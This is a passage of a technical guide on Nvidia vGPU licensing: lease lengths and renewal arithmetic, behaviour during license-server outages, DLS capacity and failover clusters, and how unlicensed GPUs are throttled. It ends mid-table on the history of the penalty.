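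A lease normally ends when the machine shuts down. It can also expire, be released by force by an administrator, or be reclaimed by the "lease sweeper", a background process on the server. A machine that loses power doesn't return its license, so the license normally stays out of the pool until the lease expires.

The server keeps a history of past leases, which an administrator can export as a CSV file. It deletes entries older than a retention period that the customer chooses. According to Nvidia's user guide, a DLS appliance also deletes the whole history if its free disk space falls to about 1 gigabyte. Regular exports would preserve the records, which could be useful as evidence in an audit.

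### Which setting decides the length

The client and the server both have settings for lease length. On the client, `LicenseInterval` sets it in minutes, from 10 to 10,080 (seven days), with a default of 1,440 (one day). Windows clients read this value from the registry and Linux clients read it from `gridd.conf`. Nvidia moved its Windows licensing settings to a different registry key in vGPU software 15.0, so an administrator following older instructions could put the value in a key that newer drivers don't read.

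The server has three settings:

- **Lease Duration** applies when the client doesn't ask for a particular length.
- **Maximum Lease Duration** shortens any request that is longer.
- **Minimum Lease Duration** lengthens any request that is shorter.

The client's choice therefore wins as long as it falls between the server's minimum and maximum. Outside that range, the server's limit wins. If the client requests a length *c*, and the server's minimum and maximum are *m* and *M*, the lease lasts

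L = min(max(c, m), M).

If the client makes no request, L is simply the server's Lease Duration. Suppose an administrator sets a default of one day, a minimum of one hour and a maximum of three days:

| `LicenseInterval` on the client | Length of the lease | Which setting decides |
|---|---|---|
| Not set | 1 day | Server's Lease Duration |
| 480 minutes | 8 hours | Client's request |
| 10,080 minutes | 3 days | Server's maximum |
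| 10 minutes | 1 hour | Server's minimum |

According to Nvidia, the client requests a lease length only if somebody has set `LicenseInterval`. Otherwise the server's default applies. The first row may therefore surprise an administrator who has read that `LicenseInterval` defaults to one day. With default settings, the lease probably lasts one day either way, which fits the sample output from June 2025, in which a lease ran until the next morning.

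Some of Nvidia's pages still reflect the older default of seven days. According to a known-issue note for vGPU software 19, switched-off machines keep their licenses for seven days before the licenses become available to others. To find the lease length on a particular client, an administrator can run `nvidia-smi -q` just after the client obtains a license and read the expiry time. The command prints that time in GMT, but the timestamp at the top of the output has no time zone and is presumably local. In one of Nvidia's samples, the license appears to have expired twelve minutes before the command ran, although its status is "Licensed".

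An administrator can choose these settings for a whole server or for one allocation, and the allocation's settings take priority. On CLS, where one server can hold several allocations, a company could give office desktops one-day leases and test machines one-hour leases. The expiry date of the client configuration token does not affect lease length.

These details come from the guide for version 3.6.1, which Nvidia (2026) released in April. Nvidia's release notes for version 4.0.0 list no changes to lease lengths or renewal.

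### Renewal and the least time a client has left

A client doesn't wait until its lease is about to expire. The server has a setting called Default Renewal Period, which is the percentage of the lease that must pass before the client can renew. If the lease lasts L and this percentage, written as a fraction, is r, then

renewal interval = r × L.

In Nvidia's example, the lease lasts one day and the renewal period is 20%, so the client tries to renew every 4.8 hours. If it can't reach the server at that point, it still has 19.2 hours before the license expires.

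This gives a general formula for how long a client can continue after the server disappears. Suppose the client renews successfully at time 0 and gets a full new lease, which runs until time L. Its next attempt comes at time r × L. If the server disappears at some time s between the two, the client has L − s left. The worst case is a server that disappears just before the next renewal, when s is almost r × L. The least time any client has left is therefore

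L − r × L = (1 − r) × L.

In the best case, the server becomes unreachable just after a renewal, and the client has almost the whole lease period L left. With a one-day lease and a 20% renewal period, every client that already holds a license can continue for between 19.2 and 24 hours.

Nvidia's client licensing guide for release 16 gives the limit as "up to 1 day", which is correct but describes only the best case. A company that planned for a full day would lose its first licenses almost five hours early.

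Nvidia's user guide doesn't give the default renewal percentage. The 20% appears only in the example. For its tests of how many clients a server can handle, Nvidia used 15%, and this is probably the default, since the company had little reason to change the setting for a test of normal operation. An administrator can check the actual value on the server's settings page. The difference matters little in practice:

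| Lease | Renewal interval at 15% | Least time left at 15% | Renewal interval at 20% | Least time left at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 8 hours | 1.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 1.6 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 1 day | 3.6 hours | 20.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 19.2 hours |
| 7 days | 25.2 hours | 142.8 hours | 33.6 hours | 134.4 hours |

Lowering the renewal percentage from 20% to 15% adds only 1.2 hours to the minimum time left on a one-day lease. Even a client that renewed constantly would never have more than the full lease length left, so a customer who needs much more protection has to lengthen the lease.

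According to Nvidia's *Licensing Issues*, a client that obtains its lease on the last day of an entitlement may be unable to renew it, and the lease may expire early. Leases obtained before that day renew normally and move to the customer's next entitlement. The problem could affect a large share of an office's desktops, because many people start their machines in the morning. If a subscription ended on 31 December and its replacement was already on the portal, a desktop that had been on since 30 December should keep its license, but one that booted on the 31st might lose it. Nvidia advises customers to obtain leases at least a day before the entitlement ends, which could mean leaving virtual desktops on for one night.

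### An outage across a fleet

When a license server fails, the licenses in a large group of machines lapse at different times. Suppose a company has 1,000 virtual desktops with one-day leases and a 20% renewal period, and their most recent renewals are spread evenly over the 4.8 hours before the server fails at noon on Monday. The GPUs are unaffected for 19.2 hours, until the first licenses lapse at 7:12 on Tuesday morning. About 208 licenses then lapse each hour. Half have lapsed by 9:36 and all of them by noon, 24 hours after the failure.

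The spread depends on when the machines started. If all 1,000 had booted at 8:00 on Monday, perhaps after maintenance, they would all be due to renew at 12:48. A failure at noon would leave each with 20 hours on its lease, and they would all lose their licenses at about 8:00 on Tuesday.

With seven-day leases, each client renews every 33.6 hours. The first licenses lapse 134.4 hours after the failure, early on Sunday, and the last at noon on the following Monday. The company has more than five days to repair or replace the server before the failure affects any running desktop.

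With ten-minute leases, clients renew every two minutes. If they lose contact with the server, the first licenses lapse after eight minutes and the last after ten. A DLS appliance's services can take up to ten minutes to start after an upgrade, so a routine upgrade could outlast every lease. Leases this short are probably useful only for testing.

These times apply only to machines that stay on. A client that boots during the outage has no lease and runs normally for only 20 minutes. If the company's employees shut down their desktops on Monday evening, most of them would have slow GPUs soon after they started work on Tuesday, even with a seven-day lease. If the administrator has tied licenses to logins, logging out and back in causes the same problem, because the user then needs a new license. During an outage, the safest course is to leave machines running and users logged in, and to avoid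 rebooting clients to fix other problems.

The behavior is the same whether the client has lost contact with CLS or DLS, and Nvidia confirms that it is also the same with the old license server. The likely causes differ, because a failed internet connection at a company's office would cut its clients off from CLS, while clients of an on-premises DLS appliance could still renew their licenses.

The company may have plenty of warning before licenses expire. Among 1,000 clients that each renew every 4.8 hours, with renewals evenly spread, one tries to renew about every 17 seconds, so the first failure appears in a client's log almost immediately. A given client might not detect the problem for almost 4.8 hours. Windows clients show a pop-up when a renewal fails and another when the license expires. On Linux, the driver writes only to the log. An administrator can hide the Windows messages, but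 one of the settings for this, `DisableSpecificPopups`, hides the notice of a failed renewal along with the routine ones, so users would see no warning until the license expired.

DLS can also email an administrator about lease failures, but a fault kept the appliance from sending these alerts until Nvidia fixed it in version 4.0.0. Customers on earlier versions shouldn't depend on them.

### Choosing a length

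A customer can also use the formula to choose a lease length. For every running client to survive an outage of length T, (1 − r) × L must be at least T, so the lease must last at least T ÷ (1 − r). For example, a company might want its machines to keep working if the server fails at 18:00 on Friday and nobody notices until 9:00 on Monday. That is 63 hours, and the company might allow four more for repairs. With a 20% renewal period, it needs a lease of at least 67 ÷ 0.8 = 83.75 hours. Setting `LicenseInterval` to 5,040 minutes (84 hours) would be just enough, provided the server's maximum allows it.

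The main reason to choose a shorter lease is to get licenses back sooner from machines that failed to return them. Nvidia recommends shortening `LicenseInterval` for customers who often switch off virtual machines without a clean shutdown, for example in automated testing. In a VMware forum thread, an administrator called Pascal said he had reduced the lease to 480 minutes for this reason but still saw more licenses in use than he expected. Another administrator in the thread was satisfied with 240 minutes.

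Shorter leases leave less time to deal with an outage. With a 20% renewal period, an eight-hour lease guarantees only 6.4 hours of operation without the server. If the server failed at 22:00, the first licenses would lapse at 4:24, probably before anyone arrived to fix it. One-day leases would last until at least 17:12 the next day. Shorter leases also put more load on the server, because clients renew more often.

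A short lease also lets an administrator withdraw licenses faster. If the server stops renewing, running clients lose their licenses between (1 − r) × L and L later, as they would in an outage. A customer that wants its machines to survive a five-day server failure therefore can't also cut them all off within an hour just by stopping renewals. That would require one-hour leases, which would also expire within an hour if the server broke down.

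An administrator planning to withdraw licenses could probably reduce the delay by shortening the leases first. Suppose the clients hold seven-day leases, and the administrator lowers the server's maximum to one hour. All the running clients should contact the server within the next 33.6 hours. If each renewal resets the expiry time to one hour away, the administrator could then stop the renewals, and all the licenses would lapse within 34.6 hours of the first change, instead of up to 168. Nvidia doesn't explain whether a renewal can bring an expiry time forward, so an administrator should test this first. The method also works only for clients that can reach the server, and a client disconnected from the beginning would keep its original lease.

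Someone who controls the client might try to extend a lease by setting the clock back. According to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license with the error*, the driver can't obtain a new license if its clock differs from the server's by more than ten minutes.

For most offices, the default of one day is a reasonable compromise. It covers an overnight failure, and a license held by a crashed machine returns to the pool by the next day. A research group that runs long computations on a few virtual machines may prefer seven days, because it has little need to share licenses and a lapse could disrupt days of work.

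### Keeping a lease while the machine is off

The server has an Offline Lease setting, which Nvidia says lets clients keep their licenses even when powered off. A client that started up again during an outage could presumably use the rest of its lease, which would solve the problem of employees shutting down their desktops in the evening.

A lease continues to run while the machine is off, and the driver can't renew it during that time. Suppose an employee shuts down a desktop at 18:00 and starts it at 9:00 the next day, when the server is unreachable. With a one-day lease and a 20% renewal period, the lease has between 19.2 and 24 hours left at shutdown. After 15 hours off, it has between 4.2 and 9 hours left, so it might expire before the end of the working day.

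If a machine loses its connection from 18:00 on Friday to 9:00 on Monday, it is offline for 63 hours. A one-day lease would lapse on Saturday. A seven-day lease would still have between 71.4 and 105 hours left on Monday morning, enough to last into Thursday. Offline leases are therefore most useful when they are long, for machines with unreliable connections.

The disadvantage is that a machine keeps its license while it is off. If 500 employees share 300 licenses and work in shifts, the machines of people who have gone home could hold licenses that the next shift needs. Offline leases make sense for a customer with about as many licenses as machines. They would be a poor choice for temporary virtual machines that the customer deletes after each session, because the license would stay assigned to a machine that no longer existed.

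An offline lease still depends on the server more than a node-locked license does, because the client has to contact the server at least once during each lease. A client that requests its own lease length can therefore go at most seven days without contact.

### Lending more licenses than the customer has

When clients have taken every license in the allocation, the server can issue extra leases for a limited time, up to a fixed percentage of the total. In Nvidia's example, a customer with 100 concurrent-user licenses can have up to 10 more in use. At the same rate, the company with 300 vPC licenses could briefly run 330 licensed desktops. The settings page shows the percentage, but the customer can't change it. The server may warn the administrator while the extra leases are in use.

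Nvidia doesn't specify how long the "limited period" lasts, so customers can't rely on the extra leases when planning. They are probably meant for short peaks, such as a morning when more people than usual log in, or for times when several machines have crashed and their old leases haven't expired. A customer with 100 licenses could have eight still assigned to crashed machines and still run 100 desktops.

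The allowance doesn't help in an outage, because only a working server can issue the extra leases. It also probably doesn't change what the customer owes. The license agreement limits use to the number of licenses purchased, and an auditor could see from the lease history that 110 machines had held licenses at once. A company that regularly receives these warnings may need to buy more licenses, or check whether machines are failing to return the ones it has.

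## Server capacity, failover and outages

The load on a license server depends on how many clients it has and how often they renew their licenses. Nvidia has to provide enough capacity for CLS, while a customer that runs a DLS appliance has to choose its size and arrange a backup.

### How many clients one server can handle

Nvidia measured three sizes of DLS appliance, the smallest of which is the minimum it supports:

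| Virtual processors | Memory | Clients per second | Average response time | Maximum clients with 12-hour leases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 GB | 5 | 74 ms | 32,000 |
| 6 | 12 GB | 9 | 84 ms | 58,000 |
| 8 | 16 GB | 13 | 87 ms | 84,000 |

The tests of clients per second used 3 GHz processors. Nvidia lists 2.6 GHz for the maximum numbers of clients, although it calculated those maximums from the same rates. The container version of DLS was tested on a machine running nothing else, so an appliance on a busy host may be slower. Each added processor also requires 2 GB of memory, or some of the appliance's services may fail. These figures come from the guide for version 3.6.1, and Nvidia's release notes for version 4.0.0 contain no new ones.

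Nvidia calculates the maximum number of clients with this formula:

maximum clients = clients per second × 60 × (renewal percentage ÷ 100) × lease in hours × 60.

The two 60s convert hours into seconds, and the renewal percentage multiplied by the lease length is the renewal interval. The formula therefore simplifies to

maximum clients = clients per second × renewal interval in seconds.

Each client renews its license once per renewal interval, so a server keeps up if it can process all its clients' renewals in that time. Nvidia used 12-hour leases and a 15% renewal period, which gives an interval of 1.8 hours, or 6,480 seconds. At 5 clients per second, the smallest appliance can handle 32,400 clients, which Nvidia rounds to 32,000.

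A CLS server can process up to 40 clients per second, with an average response time of 436 milliseconds. The table below compares it with two sizes of DLS appliance, again with a 15% renewal period. The CLS column and the 12-hour row are Nvidia's figures, and the other DLS figures follow from the formula.

| Lease | Renewal interval | DLS, 4 processors | DLS, 8 processors | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
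| 10 minutes | 90 seconds | 450 | 1,170 | 3,500 |
| 1 hour | 9 minutes | 2,700 | 7,000 | 21,000 |
| 12 hours | 1.8 hours | 32,000 | 84,000 | 259,000 |
| 1 day | 3.6 hours | 65,000 | 168,000 | 518,000 |

Most companies will never reach these limits with one-day leases. A company with 1,000 virtual desktops would use less than 2% of the smallest appliance's capacity.

### Renewals for 100,000 GPUs

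The same formula gives the load from a very large AI data center. If it has 100,000 GPUs, each assigned to its own client, and the clients renew after 15% of the lease, the number of renewals per second is 100,000 divided by 15% of the lease length in seconds.

| Lease | Renewals per second | DLS appliances needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.1 | One with 4 processors |
| 1 day | 7.7 | One with 6 processors |
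| 1 hour | 185 | Fifteen with 8 processors |
| 10 minutes | 1,111 | Eighty-six with 8 processors |

Shortening the lease from a day to an hour multiplies the load on the license servers by 24, but their hardware would still be cheap. Fifteen appliances, each with a standby, would need 240 virtual processors and 480 GB of memory in total, which a few ordinary servers could provide. The GPUs would fill 12,500 servers, with eight GPUs in each.

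The main drawback of short leases is the risk from an outage. If the server fails, a one-day lease leaves every running client with at least 20.4 hours on its lease, but a one-hour lease might leave only 51 minutes. With one-hour leases, the operator would need staff or automatic systems ready to restore the service at any time of day.

The operator would also have to divide the clients among the fifteen appliances, giving each group its own allocation and configuration token. With CLS, 185 renewals per second is more than four times the published rate of 40 clients per second for one server. Nvidia states that the cloud service scales to maintain its measured performance, but this doesn't necessarily mean it can exceed that rate for one customer. The customer could create five CLS servers and split the clients among them.

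If each client had eight GPUs, there would be only 12,500 clients and about 23 renewals per second with one-hour leases. But each client would then need eight compute licenses, and Nvidia doesn't specify whether renewing eight takes longer than renewing one.

### When many clients start at once

The sizing formula works only if renewals are spread fairly evenly. After a power failure, thousands of clients might boot and request licenses within a few minutes. Nvidia tested such bursts on CLS and on a DLS appliance with 4 processors and 8 GB of memory. The "arrival" columns show the period over which the clients made their requests.

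| Clients | DLS arrival | DLS processing time | CLS arrival | CLS processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 second | 5 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 50 seconds | 2 seconds | 1 minute |
| 5,000 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 min 40 s | 5 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10 minutes | 8 min 42 s | 3 min 20 s | 10 minutes |

Both servers finished every test within 20 minutes, which is how long an unlicensed GPU works normally after boot. A company with up to 10,000 clients can probably restart them all without any GPU slowing down.

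These results are hard to reconcile with the rates above. The DLS appliance served between 17 and 20 clients per second, although its published rate is 5, while CLS served at most 17, compared with a published rate of 40. Nvidia warns that the burst tests don't measure throughput and that the times are only illustrative, because they depend on how the simulated clients retry. CLS may have been slower because Nvidia's portal accepts only 100 requests at once. If 1,000 clients made requests within two seconds, many probably had to try again.

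For the data center with 100,000 GPUs, a mass restart would be more demanding than normal operation with one-day leases. At its published rate, the appliance with 6 processors could license only 10,800 clients in 20 minutes. The remaining GPUs, almost 90,000, would begin to slow down, and licensing them all would take about three more hours. Licensing all 100,000 within 20 minutes would take 83 clients per second, or seven of the largest appliances. Those seven could also handle three-hour leases, which need about 62 renewals per second. An operator that had prepared for a mass restart could therefore shorten its leases from one day to three hours without buying more capacity.

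### Clusters of DLS appliances

A customer can protect against the failure of one appliance by joining two to nine appliances in a high-availability cluster. One appliance, the primary, issues and renews all the licenses and continually sends its lease records to the others, the secondaries, so that one of them can take over. Extra secondaries add protection but no capacity, so a cluster of nine large appliances still processes only about 13 clients per second.

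A program on every appliance runs health checks, which Nvidia calls heartbeat checks. The cluster switches to another primary if any of these problems occurs:

- One of the appliance's services stops responding.
- The database doesn't answer a simple query.
- Processor, memory or disk use exceeds a set limit.
- Too many client authorizations or lease requests fail within a given period.
- A secondary finds that the primary is down or can't report how many leases it has issued.

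If the primary fails and there are several secondaries, the one that has been running longest takes over. The failed appliance returns as a secondary and doesn't automatically become primary again. An administrator can also choose a new primary by hand, for example before maintenance.

Failover typically takes 30 to 60 seconds, so clients that already hold a license shouldn't lose it, even with ten-minute leases.

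Creating a cluster takes about ten minutes, and every appliance must run the same version of the software. A cluster can have two appliances by default. To build a larger one, the administrator has to raise the limit on each appliance first and can't change it later. After creating a cluster or removing an appliance from one, the administrator has to generate a new client configuration token, presumably because the old token contains the wrong set of addresses. It's therefore easier to build the cluster before copying tokens to thousands of clients.

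Since version 3.6.0, Nvidia has also offered a virtual IP address shared by the whole cluster. Clients always connect to this address, and the current primary receives their requests. During failover, the new primary checks that no other machine is still using the address, to avoid a conflict, then takes it over and announces the change to the local network. The clients need no new settings. The virtual address works only with the virtual machine version of DLS, and all the appliances must be on the same local network segment, which could rule it out for a company with appliances in two distant data centers.

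For DLS running in containers, Nvidia tells customers in its guide for version 3.6.1 to put each member of a DLS cluster on a separate Kubernetes cluster (Kubernetes is a system for managing containers), because the licensing software can misbehave if they share one. Version 4.0.0 adds a tool for running several copies of the DLS container under Kubernetes. Nvidia doesn't explain in its release notes whether those copies share the work or serve only as backups, so they may not increase capacity.

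CLS can't act as a standby in a DLS cluster. Nvidia allows a customer to use both services, but each needs its own allocation and serves its own group of clients. If a whole DLS cluster failed beyond repair, the customer could probably recover its licenses on the portal, deploy them to CLS and give the clients a new token. This would work only for clients with internet access.

### If every appliance fails

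A cluster doesn't help if all its appliances lose power. If they failed one after another, the administrator must first restart the one that failed last. An appliance that failed earlier won't work until the others have started, probably because its lease records are out of date. If they all failed at the same time, the administrator should start one, wait until it is fully running, and then start the next, because starting them together can cause a conflict.

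An operator recovering from a power failure should also start the license server before the clients. Nvidia tells administrators to wait ten minutes after a restart before checking whether the database has recovered. Clients that boot at the same time as the server could therefore use up half of the 20 minutes they have before throttling begins by the time the server is ready. The operator should preferably keep the members of the cluster on separate power supplies.

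In a two-member cluster, one failure leaves the customer with no backup, so Nvidia advises repairing the failed appliance as quickly as possible. In its guidance on virtual IP addresses, Nvidia also recommends testing failover monthly by stopping the primary's services and quarterly by switching off the primary's virtual machine.

### The outage record

Nvidia aims for CLS availability above 99.95% each month, measured as the share of requests that succeed. A request succeeds if it gets a response within three seconds without an unexpected error. If requests arrived evenly, a complete outage of 21.6 minutes in a 30-day month would use up the allowance for failed requests. An outage that short would not affect clients already running with one-day leases, but a GPU whose client booted just as the outage began could slow down briefly.

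The 99.95% figure is a target and not a guarantee. A customer can report that CLS has missed it, but Nvidia owes no compensation or further support.

There appears to be no public account of a CLS outage that gives its duration and its effect on customers. On 19 April 2025, Nvidia's status page showed 100.0% uptime over the previous 90 days for both CLS and the Licensing Portal, and listed no incidents since 5 April. This is good evidence that CLS had no long outage in that period, but it covers only three months. The page includes only incidents that significantly affect customers. If it rounds uptime to the nearest tenth of a percent, up to about 65 minutes of downtime could appear as 100.0%.

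Customers have reported license failures lasting several days, but the server isn't always the cause. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Nvidia-gridd failed to acquire license*, an administrator reported that all of an organization's virtual machines had failed to get licenses for days, with the error "No pool features found". Recreating the license server didn't help. Another user had the same error with DLS, so a CLS outage couldn't explain that case. The message suggests that the server was working but couldn't find a suitable license in its pool.

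The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) had a licensing outage after an engineer reinstalled its DLS server on Friday 15 March 2024, according to NTNU's *Ongoing incident* (2024). The IT department had not documented the server's purpose, so the engineer thought nobody used it. The server supplied licenses to GPU virtual machines on all of the university's OpenStack cloud platforms. Staff noticed the problem at 13:49 on Tuesday 19 March, when new machines couldn't get licenses, and had the server working again by 15:36.

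The repair took less than two hours, but the server had been out of service for about four days. Users also had to download a new configuration token and restart the licensing service on every running virtual machine before it could renew its license.

Most running machines had probably already lost their licenses when NTNU warned that they would lose them "over time". A log from just after the repair shows a one-day lease. If the old server used the same length, every license would have lapsed by Saturday, three days before anyone discovered the cause. The log comes from a Linux machine, where no pop-up would have appeared, so users may have had slow GPUs all weekend without knowing why.

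## How an unlicensed GPU is slowed down

If a client boots without a license, its GPU works normally for 20 minutes. The driver then restricts it, and tightens the restrictions 24 hours after boot. The client licensing guide that Nvidia published for release 16 gives this schedule:

| Time since boot | Frame rate | CUDA | GPU resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Normal | Normal | Normal |
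| 20 minutes to 24 hours | At most 15 frames per second | Slower | Normal |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stops working, and programs that call it get errors | Limited on vGPUs |

The times are measured from when the virtual machine booted and the graphics driver loaded. A later edition of Nvidia's guide keeps both thresholds. The schedule applies to vGPUs and to physical GPUs for which the driver checks for a vWS license. It doesn't apply to uses for which Nvidia enforces licensing only by contract.

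Nvidia doesn't define the "GPU resource allocations" that it limits after 24 hours. They are probably the memory and other objects that a program requests from the driver. According to the guide, the limit prevents some programs from drawing or running correctly and causes others to report errors when they start.

### Desktops, rendering and computation

The frame rate is the number of new images the GPU produces each second. A desktop running at 60 frames per second shows a new image every 17 milliseconds. At 15 frames per second the gap is 67 milliseconds, and moving windows and scrolling text look jerky. At 3 frames per second the gap is a third of a second. Someone typing six letters a second would see them appear two at a time, and a film shot at 24 frames per second would be missing seven of every eight images.

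The frame-rate cap doesn't slow the computer's main processor, so a spreadsheet should recalculate as fast as before, although the user sees the result slightly later. The user could easily blame the network or the remote desktop software for the delay. In a support article, Citrix, which makes such software, traced a graphics problem with its Linux desktops to the cap of three frames per second.

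If a user shut down an unlicensed office desktop every evening, it would work normally for 20 minutes each morning, then run at 15 frames per second for the rest of the day, without ever reaching the 24-hour threshold. If the user left it on overnight, it would be almost unusable by the following afternoon.

Suppose a designer exports a five-minute animation at 30 frames per second, or 9,000 frames, on a GPU that can draw 60 frames a second. The export normally takes two and a half minutes. If the frame-rate cap applies, it takes 10 minutes at 15 frames per second and 50 minutes at 3. Nvidia doesn't specify whether the cap covers images that a program saves without displaying them, so it might not slow an export that works this way.

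Film-quality rendering can take many seconds per frame, so a limit of 15 or even 3 frames per second doesn't affect it. But many rendering programs use CUDA, which slows down after 20 minutes without a license and fails after 24 hours. If an unlicensed machine booted at 18:00 on Friday and began rendering, it would slow down at 18:20 and the job would fail at about 18:00 on Saturday. A program that saves each finished frame would lose only the one in progress.

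A computing job has the same two problems. Whether it can finish before CUDA stops depends on how much speed the GPU keeps after the first 20 minutes. Suppose the job starts at boot and needs W hours at full speed, and the slowed GPU runs at a fraction f of its normal speed. The GPU works normally for a third of an hour and slowly for the remaining 23⅔ hours, so the job finishes in time if

⅓ + f × 23⅔ ≥ W.

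A two-hour job would finish if the GPU kept at least 7% of its speed, but a ten-hour job would need 41% and a twenty-hour job 83%. Long jobs on an unlicensed machine could therefore lose their work unless they save their progress regularly.

An unlicensed virtual machine can also slow down others that are training a model with it. If the machines exchange results after every step, they all have to wait for the slowest. An unlicensed machine that answers users' requests with a trained model would respond more slowly after 20 minutes, perhaps so slowly that requests time out, and would return errors after a day.

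### Compute vGPUs under AI Enterprise

The schedule above comes from the guide for the graphics products. According to Nvidia's current AI Enterprise licensing page, vGPU for Compute has the same 20-minute period, but its compute performance then drops straight to an idle level. The page doesn't mention a 24-hour threshold.

Compute vGPUs used to follow the general schedule. Under Nvidia's guide for release 11, CUDA would have stopped working on them after a day. On an older AI Enterprise page, Nvidia says only that performance "degrades over time". Nvidia doesn't explain whether CUDA calls on a compute vGPU still fail eventually or whether the GPU stays at the idle level indefinitely.

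A training job makes little progress whether it stops with an error or continues very slowly, but an operator is more likely to notice the error. A job slowed to the idle level could occupy a machine for days without finishing, so it's worth monitoring the license status as well as whether the program is still running.

On a shared GPU, the "idle level" limit probably applies to the work that one virtual machine can send to the GPU, not to the chip's clock speed. Lowering the chip to its idle clock speed would also slow down other users' licensed virtual machines.

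### How much CUDA slows down

Nvidia doesn't publish a figure for the slowdown, and no public benchmark appears to compare CUDA performance on licensed and unlicensed vGPUs. The fraction f in the formula is therefore unknown for the graphics products, and "an idle level" gives only a rough idea of it for compute vGPUs.

The closest thing to a test is a thread on the forum of Proxmox, a hypervisor, titled *Throttled Performance After Set Amount of Time*. A user with a Tesla P100 reported that virtual machines slowed down after a while. The GPU never got hotter than 45°C, so overheating was an unlikely cause. The user let one machine run until it slowed down and then started a second, which ran at full power for about 20 minutes before slowing down too.

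The user had not identified the cause, but the 20 minutes match Nvidia's schedule. If licensing was responsible, each virtual machine has its own countdown, and the driver can restrict one while another on the same card works normally.

An administrator could measure the slowdown by running a short CUDA program 10 minutes after an unlicensed boot and again after 30 minutes. The two runs would give the value of f, provided no other guest was using the GPU during either one.

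### Which software applies the limits

Nvidia doesn't document which part of its software enforces the schedule, but the evidence points to the driver on the licensed client. The countdown depends on when that driver loaded, and the Windows licensing settings are in the driver's section of the registry. A background service that comes with the driver, called `nvidia-gridd` on Linux, requests the license.

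Bare-metal deployments provide stronger evidence because they don't use the Virtual GPU Manager. An unlicensed workstation GPU in one is still slowed down on the same schedule, so the client's driver must be able to apply at least the limits on frame rate and CUDA without help from a host.

The Virtual GPU Manager may also be involved, because the limit on resource allocations applies only to vGPUs. Nvidia's licensing guides don't mention any role for the GPU's hardware or firmware, but either could still play one.

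### When a working lease expires

Nvidia gives a clear schedule for a client that boots without a license, but not for one that loses its license. That client keeps full performance until its lease expires. After that, the guide for the graphics products says only that the client "will be warned of license expiration". The AI Enterprise page says that "degradation begins" and continues until the client gets a license again.

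Neither document explains how severe the restrictions are at first. There are two plausible readings:

- **The countdown from boot continues.** A machine that had been on for more than 24 hours would go directly to 3 frames per second, and its CUDA programs would fail as soon as the lease expired.
- **A new countdown starts at expiry.** The machine would have up to a day at 15 frames per second, with slow but working CUDA, before the strictest limits applied.

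The schedule supports the first reading, because it measures time since boot. The help text in the Nvidia Control Panel, the settings program on Windows, supports the second, because Nvidia describes performance there as falling progressively for as long as the system "remains unlicensed". Even under the second reading, the client might not get another 20 minutes at full speed. On the AI Enterprise page, Nvidia gives 20 minutes as the grace period after boot and the rest of the lease as the grace period after a disconnection, and doesn't add the two together.

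The difference matters most for servers that run for weeks. A long computation would fail as soon as the lease expired under the first reading, while under the second the operator might have a day to restore the license or save the results.

A customer can test which reading is correct on a machine that has a graphics vGPU and has been on for more than a day. The administrator would set `LicenseInterval` to 10 minutes, confirm that the client had obtained a lease of that length, and then block its connection to the license server. After the lease expired, the administrator could tell from the frame rate which limit applied.

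The AI Enterprise page also says that a disconnected client on CLS keeps full capability for seven days by default, compared with up to one day in the graphics guides. This period is probably the length of the lease, because the page says DLS customers can configure it.

However, the lease in that page's sample output had at most about 30 hours left, whatever the machine's time zone. A client with a seven-day lease and a 20% renewal period should always have at least 134 hours left if renewals are working. The sample machine might have had a custom setting, but customers shouldn't plan for seven days without checking the expiry time on their own clients.

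### Getting full speed back

When a restricted client obtains a license, its GPU returns to full capability immediately, without a reboot. The driver keeps requesting a license while the client is restricted, so recovery normally needs no action on the client once the server is working.

Even after the GPU obtains a license, programs started while it was restricted may not recognize the licensed features until the user restarts them, according to the release 16 guide. On a physical GPU, these programs also can't use the high-resolution displays that come with vWS. A designer who opened a CAD program before the GPU was licensed might therefore have to save the work and reopen the program. A CUDA job that had already stopped with an error would not resume by itself.

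Some problems only look like licensing faults. Nvidia's list of known issues, updated on 5 November 2026, includes Linux desktops whose frame rate drops to 1 frame per second after several minutes. This is lower than either licensing cap, so a missing license is unlikely to be the cause. The list also includes sessions that freeze intermittently after a Linux machine acquires a license, and a Control Panel that wrongly shows the system as unlicensed when several sessions are active. Administrators can confirm the license status with `nvidia-smi -q` before investigating the license server.

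A reboot should also bring back some performance, because it restarts the countdown. If a desktop had reached 3 frames per second and the server was still down, rebooting the desktop would give the user 20 minutes at full speed and then 15 frames per second for the rest of the day. CUDA would work again, although slowly. Rebooting is a mistake while a client still has a valid lease, but it can help after the strictest limits have begun, though the customer still needs a license.

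### From server failure to full restriction

The following example uses two office desktops with graphics vGPUs, one-day leases and a 20% renewal period. Desktop A boots at 8:00 on Monday and gets a license. The license server fails at noon, so Desktop B, which boots an hour later, can't get a license.

| Time | Desktop A | Desktop B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 8:00 | Boots and receives a lease until Tuesday 8:00 | Off |
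| Monday 12:00 | Server fails, GPU works normally | Off |
| Monday 12:48 | Renewal fails, GPU works normally | Off |
| Monday 13:00 | Works normally | Boots without a license, GPU works normally |
| Monday 13:20 | Works normally | 15 frames per second, slow CUDA |
| Tuesday 8:00 | Lease expires and restrictions begin | 15 frames per second, slow CUDA |
| Tuesday 13:00 | Restricted, but the severity is undocumented | 3 frames per second, CUDA fails |
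| Wednesday 8:00 | 3 frames per second and no CUDA, at the latest | 3 frames per second, CUDA fails |

Desktop B reaches the strictest limits 25 hours after the server fails. Desktop A reaches them after 20 hours if its countdown started at boot, or after 44 hours if a new countdown starts when the lease expires. A machine that has been on for several days and renewed its lease just before the failure could take up to 48 hours to reach them.

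If staff repaired the server at 10:00 on Tuesday, both desktops should return to full speed as soon as their next requests succeeded. Desktop A would have been restricted for two hours, and desktop B would have been slow since the previous afternoon.

The 20-minute and lease periods work the same way for compute vGPUs, but the throttling is more severe. An unlicensed virtual machine booted at 13:00 on Monday would fall to the idle level at 13:20, while one with a valid one-day lease could continue computing until Tuesday morning.

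### How the penalty has changed

Nvidia has made the penalty for a missing license both stricter and more lenient over the years. The table shows what happened to a vGPU whose client booted without a license:

| Release | Restrictions | When they began |
|---|---|---|
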